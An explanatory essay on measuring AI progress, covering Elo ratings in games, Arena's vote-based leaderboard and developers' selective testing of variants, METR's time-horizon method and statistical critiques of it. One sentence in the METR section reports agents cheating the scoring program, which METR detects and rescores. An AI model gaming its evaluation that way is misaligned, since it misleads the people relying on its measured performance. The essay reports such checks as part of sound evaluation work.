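They also rated the leading human entrants in seven programming contests that each lasted 10 to 14 days. The humans' curves bent upwards, with later doublings of time bringing larger gains. In one contest with a shared clock, the ten best humans overtook agents that had led early and then levelled off. This is some evidence that people keep learning about a problem for longer than current agents do. But the researchers chose the humans by their final rank, which favours people who improved late, so the upward bend may partly reflect that choice.

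The argument for contests has a weakness, which follows from the same mathematics. Suppose the scores of attempts follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best of ten attempts scores 65, the best of a hundred 75, the best of a thousand 82 and the best of ten thousand 89. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 Elo points but raises the score by less than the one before. In chess a narrow win counts as much as a crushing one, but someone who hires an agent to write faster software cares how much faster it is. The odds of beating a rival program are a poor measure for that purpose, even if the rating predicts them accurately.

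### Perfect play and draws

An Elo scale has no maximum, but the game being played may limit how high ratings can go. Nobody can beat a perfect player of Hex, so Jones's ratings stop rising at that level. The compute needed to reach perfect play grew sevenfold with each step up in board size. In Connect Four, the largest networks of Neumann and Gros came within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly. At that point the straight-line trend ended, and extra compute stopped adding rating points because the networks were already playing almost perfectly.

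Nobody knows what rating perfect chess would earn. In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel argues that no player or program will ever get much beyond 4000. Draws already impose a tighter limit. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at around 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top programs. If 95% of games are drawn and the stronger side wins all the rest, it scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 17 Elo points. Extra skill would widen that lead only if it made the weaker side lose more games.

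The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They call this a convincing win, but it corresponds to a rating difference of only about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the difference would be 391. Frequent draws also caused problems in correspondence chess, in which players may take weeks over a move. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), its international federation commissioned a replacement for its Elo-based system in 2021, largely because top players drew so often that their ratings hardly responded to results.

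To reduce draws, testers of chess programs start games from positions that already favour one side, and have each program play both sides. Pohl, in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected his collection of such positions to cut draws in Stockfish's tests from about 90% to about 50%. That would raise the largest lead the tests could register from 35 Elo points to 191, with no change to the programs. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points on its predecessor and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

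So the size of an Elo gap depends on the starting positions and how much luck the game allows, as well as on the players. Neumann and Gros added a little randomness to their players' choice of moves, because otherwise every match between the same two players would have been identical. They kept it low because more randomness would have shrunk the rating gaps. A 200-point lead means the same expected score whatever the game, but the difference in skill behind it may vary.

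### Cycles and changing opponents

The Elo formula makes a testable prediction. If A beats B at odds of ten to one, and B beats C at ten to one, then A should beat C at a hundred to one. Equal steps on the scale have meaning because odds multiply in this way, but the prediction fails whenever players beat each other in a cycle. Jones calls this assumption Elo's central limitation and gives rock-paper-scissors as the extreme case. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each three times in four, all three get the same rating, so the formula wrongly predicts an even match for every pair.

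Large rating gaps are hard to check directly, even without cycles. The weakest Connect Four player was nearly 1,200 points below perfect play and should have won about one game in a thousand. Several players never beat the perfect program at all, so a fit to those games alone gave them a rating of minus infinity. Neumann and Gros therefore added weakened versions of the perfect program, which gave every player some opponents near its own level. The slope of rating against network size barely changed, so their power law is unlikely to be an accident of which players they had trained, at least in Connect Four.

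A rating is also meaningful only relative to the pool of players in which it was earned. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out, if every chess player improved by the same amount, the differences between ratings would not change. Plotting progress over time therefore requires a fixed reference, such as old versions that stay in the pool, a random player or a perfect one. Comparisons across pools are less reliable. Thompson and colleagues compare the 3547 rating of a 2021 version of Stockfish with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. The Elo formula implies that Carlsen would score about 2% against it. But top programs now get their ratings almost entirely from playing each other, so that estimate depends on a long chain of results and not on games between the two. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge a similar limit on their video-game ratings, which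 compare agents within a closed league and don't measure how well any of them plays in absolute terms.

### Ratings from human votes

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, applies this mathematics to language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should get about 64% of the votes between them, counting a tie as half a vote. Liu and colleagues note that such ratings are based on finished answers. They don't account for how much computation a model spent on each answer, and a rise in the top rating from year to year doesn't measure returns to compute.

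Models on Arena compete for the approval of its visitors, who also choose the prompts. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a visitor may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct, so a fluent wrong answer can beat a clumsy right one. Easy prompts have much the same effect as draws in chess, because two models that both answer well will split the votes, however far apart they would be on harder questions. Arena's operators can reduce the advantage of style by including the length and formatting of answers in the statistical model, but this cannot make voters better judges of accuracy.

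A developer can earn a high rating in such a contest with a version of a model that it doesn't release. In April 2025, Meta announced a high Arena rating for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed their rules. The released version later ranked far lower.

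Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reporting that a few large companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 27 variants were equally good, the top one would on average score about two standard errors above its true rating by luck, or about 20 points if the standard error were 10.

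The operators replied that the paper's simulation was wrong to treat the variants as equally good, since some are better and a developer may reasonably choose the one people prefer. They added that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. That rule prevents a company from advertising the rating of a model nobody can use, but the winning variant's score still partly reflects luck unless votes cast after release replace or outnumber the earlier ones.

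Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. Developers can train on such data. In the paper's experiment, doing so raised a model's win rate by up to 112% in relative terms on a separate test that used Arena-style prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. A chess player who studies past games gets better at chess, but when a model gets better at Arena by training on its prompts, its rating cannot show how much of the gain carries over to other work.

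## The case for measuring by task length: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon compares each AI system with skilled people and expresses the result in minutes and hours of their work. Unlike a model's Arena rating, it therefore doesn't depend on who votes or which other models are in the pool.

Hours are a familiar unit, and a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. An employer knows roughly what a competent engineer gets done in a morning and what that morning costs, but an Elo lead of 100 points means nothing to someone new to the scale. The unit also stays fixed, so time horizons would rise if every AI system improved by the same amount, whereas the gaps between Elo ratings would not. Nguyen and Fithian call the general technique capability anchoring: tying an ability that has no natural unit to an outside quantity that people understand. They mention the Lexile Framework,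 a scale for reading ability, as an earlier example.

METR also had an empirical reason for choosing length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its research, observes that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with a lack of knowledge for any single step. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time at tasks that take people more than about four hours. The same models could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, so METR did not present length as the only source of difficulty.

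### From human times to a time horizon

METR's method starts with tasks that a computer can mark. They come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, plus a set of shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and are asked to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If four people finish in 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.8 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.75. Because the geometric mean averages the logarithms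 of the times, one slow worker affects it less. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

The agents attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and rescores any they find. The time the agent takes does not affect the result, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

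METR then fits its logistic curve to each model's results. In log-odds, the curve is a straight line in the logarithm of task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as three. Solving for the length at which the success rate is q gives the horizon:

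log₂(h) = (a − ln(q / (1 − q))) / b

At 50% the log-odds are zero, so h is 2^(a/b). At 80% the odds are four to one, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39, and h is 2^((a − 1.39)/b). An invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be 38 seconds, which helps to explain why METR doesn't publish one. To measure a 99% horizon, the suite would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

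In this example the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The ratio depends only on b, so if b is the same for every model, the two horizons double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher reliability.

An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated runs were independent, each succeeding with the fitted probability, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So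 the horizon mostly describes which tasks an agent can do, and someone who reruns a failed task will often see it fail again.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Kwa and colleagues found that task length doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 a year. METR compared this exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. METR has not adopted an S-shaped curve, because the data show no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the ceiling it predicts.

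Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out those that were no longer available, needed major changes to their software, or had been far behind the best models of their day. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. These are some of the main estimates, from both versions of the suite:

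| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures at the bottom are much less certain than those in the middle. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the original pace.

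The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the model failed. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the fitted curve crosses 50% where there is little data, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. By the time METR tested the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already concluded that extending the method to stronger systems would require even longer tasks.

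### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a new suite, TH2, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the technology news site The Information.

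A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the pace in the 2025 paper. Most of this acceleration had already appeared in METR's data before the new suite. For models released after 2023, Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days on the earlier suite, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. The new figure of about 110 days falls inside that interval, so the update continues the recent trend and is not strong evidence of a further speed-up.

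Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, where METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Long tasks are hard to time because four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional work, and some of the attempts would probably fail. But the strongest argument for the scale was that an hour of human work can be observed, and for the longest tasks in the new suite METR mostly relies on someone's judgment of how long the work would take.

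In the update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, where they did worse. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal gives the same verdict but adds that METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. These descriptions are not fully consistent, but they agree that the best model is close to the bar and has improved. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

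Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the difference. Developers improve their models partly through this method, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in most coding and mathematics. METR's original suite also required answers that a computer could check. The kinds of task that were easiest for METR to measure are therefore also the easiest for developers to train on, so the horizon probably reflects the capabilities that are improving faster. METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving at them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work.

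### Errors in the human times

METR thinks its human times are probably too long in one respect. The people it hires have never seen the task, while an employee doing equivalent work would know the code and its history. Dropping failed attempts lowers the average time, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, tests how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

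Errors in the human task times affect the trend much less than they affect the individual horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor c, every horizon is also too short by c, and correcting the error moves the whole line up a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The doubling time stays the same, which is a benefit of a ratio scale. It changes only if that factor varies with task length. For example, if the correct time is t^γ where METR recorded t, the correction multiplies the logarithm of every horizon by γ and divides the doubling time by γ.

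ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind but could not test it without more data from METR. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a person of fixed skill would need. With γ at 1.2, the doubling time would fall from seven months to 5.8. The effect would be the same if experts underestimate long tasks more than short ones, which matters more now that most of the human times are estimates.

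### Equal multiples and equal steps

A doubling of task length does not always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. In their October 2026 analysis of METR's public data for 26 AI systems, they replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula with f(log₂(t)), where f is a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer, and fitted the rest of the curve's shape to the data.

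METR had already tried splines without success, but it had fitted a separate one to each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all the systems, which gave them far more data for each part of the curve. Their fuller model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is the curve's value at the time humans take to complete it, plus one adjustment shared with the rest of its task family and another specific to the task. The model also allows repeated runs on the same task to have similar results, as the GPT-5 runs did.

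A more flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on data left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. Four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Their baseline was a variant of METR's method in which all AI systems share the same slope b, because it had beaten METR's original version in 11 of the 12. Both of their models scored better than this baseline in all 12. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction matters most for the generation of GPT-4.

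Those systems have horizons in the flat stretch. Human time is a weak predictor there of how hard a task is for an AI system, so the horizon is a poor guide to progress. A system's horizon lengthens as its ability catches up with the difficulty of longer tasks, so the horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of ability divided by the slope of f. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon normally doubles every seven months. Going from 2 to 30 minutes would normally take about 3.9 doublings, or 27 months. If the curve is only a quarter as steep in that range, the same steady improvement covers it in 7 months, which looks like a sudden leap on the chart.

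Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend looking at success rates on tasks of several lengths along with the horizon. At every task length they examined, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, a system with a 15-minute horizon beat one with a 4-minute horizon by a much smaller margin than in other jumps of similar size on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI system an ability score that isn't expressed in time. Surprisingly, after a change of unit and zero point, these scores almost coincide with the logarithms of METR's published horizons, and match them more closely than the model's own horizons do. This is because METR's straight-line fit uses a system's results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only a small part of the suite. The fit therefore recovers overall ability well even where it gets the conversion into minutes wrong. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside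 METR's 95% confidence intervals.

In effect, METR has been plotting an ability score with hours marked on the axis. This criticism does not undermine the steady rise, since none of the models uses release dates and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. The hours are less certain, and without them the steady rise in ability could not be described as a doubling. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the true curve is not straight, METR should not call its estimate a time horizon, though it would still be a valuable measure of ability. METR's November update includes its own ability index, MCI, alongside the horizon.

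The longest tasks Nguyen and Fithian had took people about 30 hours. They saw no reason for the nearly straight relationship to continue beyond that, and warned that difficulty might rise much more slowly or more steeply among longer tasks. So even if METR has estimated every human time correctly, going from 4 hours to 40 may be a larger or smaller step in ability than going from 24 minutes to 4 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

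### Beyond clean software tasks

For some kinds of work, human time hardly predicts AI success. Kwa and Cheng (2025) tried to repeat METR's analysis on other collections of tasks. For questions about videos, they found only a low correlation between human time and AI success, and they doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure. This may be because a person can need an hour to watch a film before answering an easy question about it, and the film's length does not make the question harder. Mertens and colleagues (2026) also found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

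As Nguyen and Fithian note, a single-number scale could still work for such tasks. If some are consistently harder than others for all AI systems, an ability score would be meaningful even though nobody could convert it into hours.

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and three orders of magnitude less would be 43 seconds. A model's time horizon therefore only has meaning for a particular kind of task.

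Even within software, METR advises against equating an eight-hour horizon with a professional's working day. The eight hours refer to how long a new employee or freelancer would need, and someone familiar with the project might need much less time. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions and an automatic test at the end. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 study. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring alone.

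### Tasks that last for weeks

The concept of a long task may lose its meaning as horizons grow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours and began to wonder whether the number would still mean anything. The horizon of a working week reported in November falls between the two forecasts, though METR measured it on a different task suite.

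Cotra's doubt is about whether people can divide the work. Several programmers couldn't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on everything before it. A small browser game that takes a day is a little easier to divide. A month-long project usually splits well into parts that different people can build at the same time, and a project of several years nearly always has to be split. Most large software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks.

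If that were strictly true, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could contribute to software projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. A horizon of 80 hours would then be as useful as one of 8,000. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on large projects benefit from an overall understanding that a list of assignments can't capture, and dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. Very long horizons are also ambiguous because people who spend a year on a project get regular feedback from managers and colleagues, and someone has to decide how much of it the AI system should get.

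One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. This could change the trend considerably for long tasks, but would change little for short ones, where extra people don't help. If team time grew only as the square root of the time one person needs, a task that took one person four times as long would take a team twice as long. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months in solo time would then double every 7.2 months in team time.

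## Why task length can grow exponentially while accuracy levels off

An agent that can't repair its mistakes finishes a long task only if it gets every step right. Halving its error rate per step therefore roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. This is how METR's time horizon can grow exponentially while the same models' accuracy levels off.

That reasoning assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed. Sinha and colleagues tested how language models behave on long chains of steps.

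### An experiment with running sums

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" measured execution alone by removing the need for planning and knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan and the knowledge it needed, it could fail only by carrying out the plan wrongly.

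The first test used one word per turn and seven open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

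In another test, the model got all the words in a single turn, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model could handle more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters. Models that reasoned before answering did far better:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error per step | Implied accuracy per step |
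|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 99.81% |

The last two columns follow from the formula for independent steps. These four 2025 models would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points on a chart of accuracy per step, although GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

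More computation alone did not account for the benefit of reasoning. The researchers had a non-reasoning model produce many answers and took the most common one. This used about as many tokens as reasoning would, but the improvement was small.

A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once, which would make the single-turn test too easy. The researchers therefore repeated it with chains of matrix multiplications, which are probably harder to shortcut, and got similar results. The task is still artificial, and the researchers consider progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

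### When one mistake leads to another

In the multi-turn test, accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Either the length of the history itself reduced accuracy, or the models' earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

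Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, small models had become less accurate by turn 100, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy, even in larger models, and more errors lowered it further. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a long series of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

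Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped. Telling models to recheck their work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

The assumption that steps are independent and equally reliable therefore fails, and the formula can make the horizon too long or too short. The horizon is shorter than first-step accuracy would suggest if accuracy falls as the history grows, and longer than the formula gives if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. When the horizon ends at the first mistake, as in this experiment, self-conditioning cannot shorten it because there is no earlier mistake to copy. On tasks where recovery is possible, self-conditioning does harm by making further mistakes more likely.

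Self-conditioning may be common in practice. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests of agents and estimated that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They caution that whether a step in such a task is correct is a matter of judgement.

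### Ord's half-life

In METR's tasks nobody knows how many steps there are. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by counting minutes of human work instead. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work that a person would need, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

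S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where λ is the failure rate and h = ln 2/λ. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, and h is the agent's half-life. It is also METR's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate q gives t = h · ln(q)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of h, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/70. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% success about four years after they reach 50%.

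METR's figures show a larger gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than a constant failure rate would produce. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope of its logistic curves as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which implies a ratio of a fifth. *tdko's Shortform* lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes and its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 1 to 5.5. The gap is widest for Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* puts its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about an eleventh of the 50% figure. With a constant failure rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would mean a 50% horizon of 84 minutes.

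The individual ratios are uncertain, especially for Opus 4.5, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. But they are all on the same side of one third, which is hard to attribute to noise.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long tasks can be, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. At k = 1 the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that gets through the start of a task without failing becomes less likely to fail later, and the effect is stronger for people.

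Ord had already noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would give 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's paper overstates the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, so the gap is larger than he thought.) Ord accepted Hamilton's result and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

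The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. These are the horizons that each curve gives as a share of the 50% horizon, with typical values for the slope and k:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/70 | 1/200 | 1/1,200 |

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, three minutes or half a minute, depending on the curve assumed. In the fits that Ord discusses, the Weibull and logistic curves differ even more at 99%, by a factor of 20. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

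Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that these curves cannot reveal what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour figure would predict 30% on two-hour tasks and 9% on four-hour tasks. The actual average falls more slowly because almost all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

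Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two effects. If the failure rate stays constant during each task, completing a one-hour task twice is just as likely as completing a two-hour task once. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 38% of the time, the same as a single run of a two-hour task. With a Weibull curve, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original, which is more than double if the failure rate falls during a task and less than double if it rises.

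Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising failure rate for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. In the newer release, it pointed to a rising rate for three of the five comparable models, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

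The test assumes that runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and researchers can't confirm either from METR's data. Even if both hold, k above 1 might only mean that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than human time from one task to the next. To tell whether agents get worse as they go, researchers would have to give them the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with running sums, and models that answered without reasoning got worse.

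The half-life model is also hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Under the model, an agent with a 15-minute half-life should succeed on 91% of 2-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks. The model is still a convenient approximation near the 50% horizon, but it is a poor basis for predicting success on much shorter or longer tasks.

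### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

Some forecasters think the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. If an agent could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, it would be strange if it needed four more doublings to master 160-year tasks, because those require hardly any additional skills. Similarly, going from one-day to ten-day tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks. If AI systems gain the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling should take less time than the last. A system with every skill that people use on long tasks would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could do. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues includes a version of this argument.

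If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. Starting from a seven-month doubling, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months. With a 5% reduction per doubling, it would take 140 months, and with a 20% reduction, 35. The argument doesn't determine which figure is right, and METR left this kind of forecast out of its paper because it would have depended heavily on prior beliefs.

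The data also don't show whether time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdko took its time horizon as evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Five months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole period. That is an acceleration, but it could come from either a single change of pace or a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

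One reply is that the infinite horizon comes from how horizons are measured. People have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's tasks, so a system that matched them in every skill would have the same horizon. METR also bases task lengths only on successful attempts, which becomes odd for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many other skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. A system that failed at such a task might still have every skill that people usually have, so it could surpass people in general while its horizon was still finite.

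The horizon is certain to become infinite only if it is defined as the longest task on which AI does at least as well as people. Under that definition, it jumps to infinity once AI is ahead at every task length. Something similar happened in chess, where the thinking time a grandmaster would need to beat the best program grew for decades and then became infinite, without any sudden improvement in how well the programs played.

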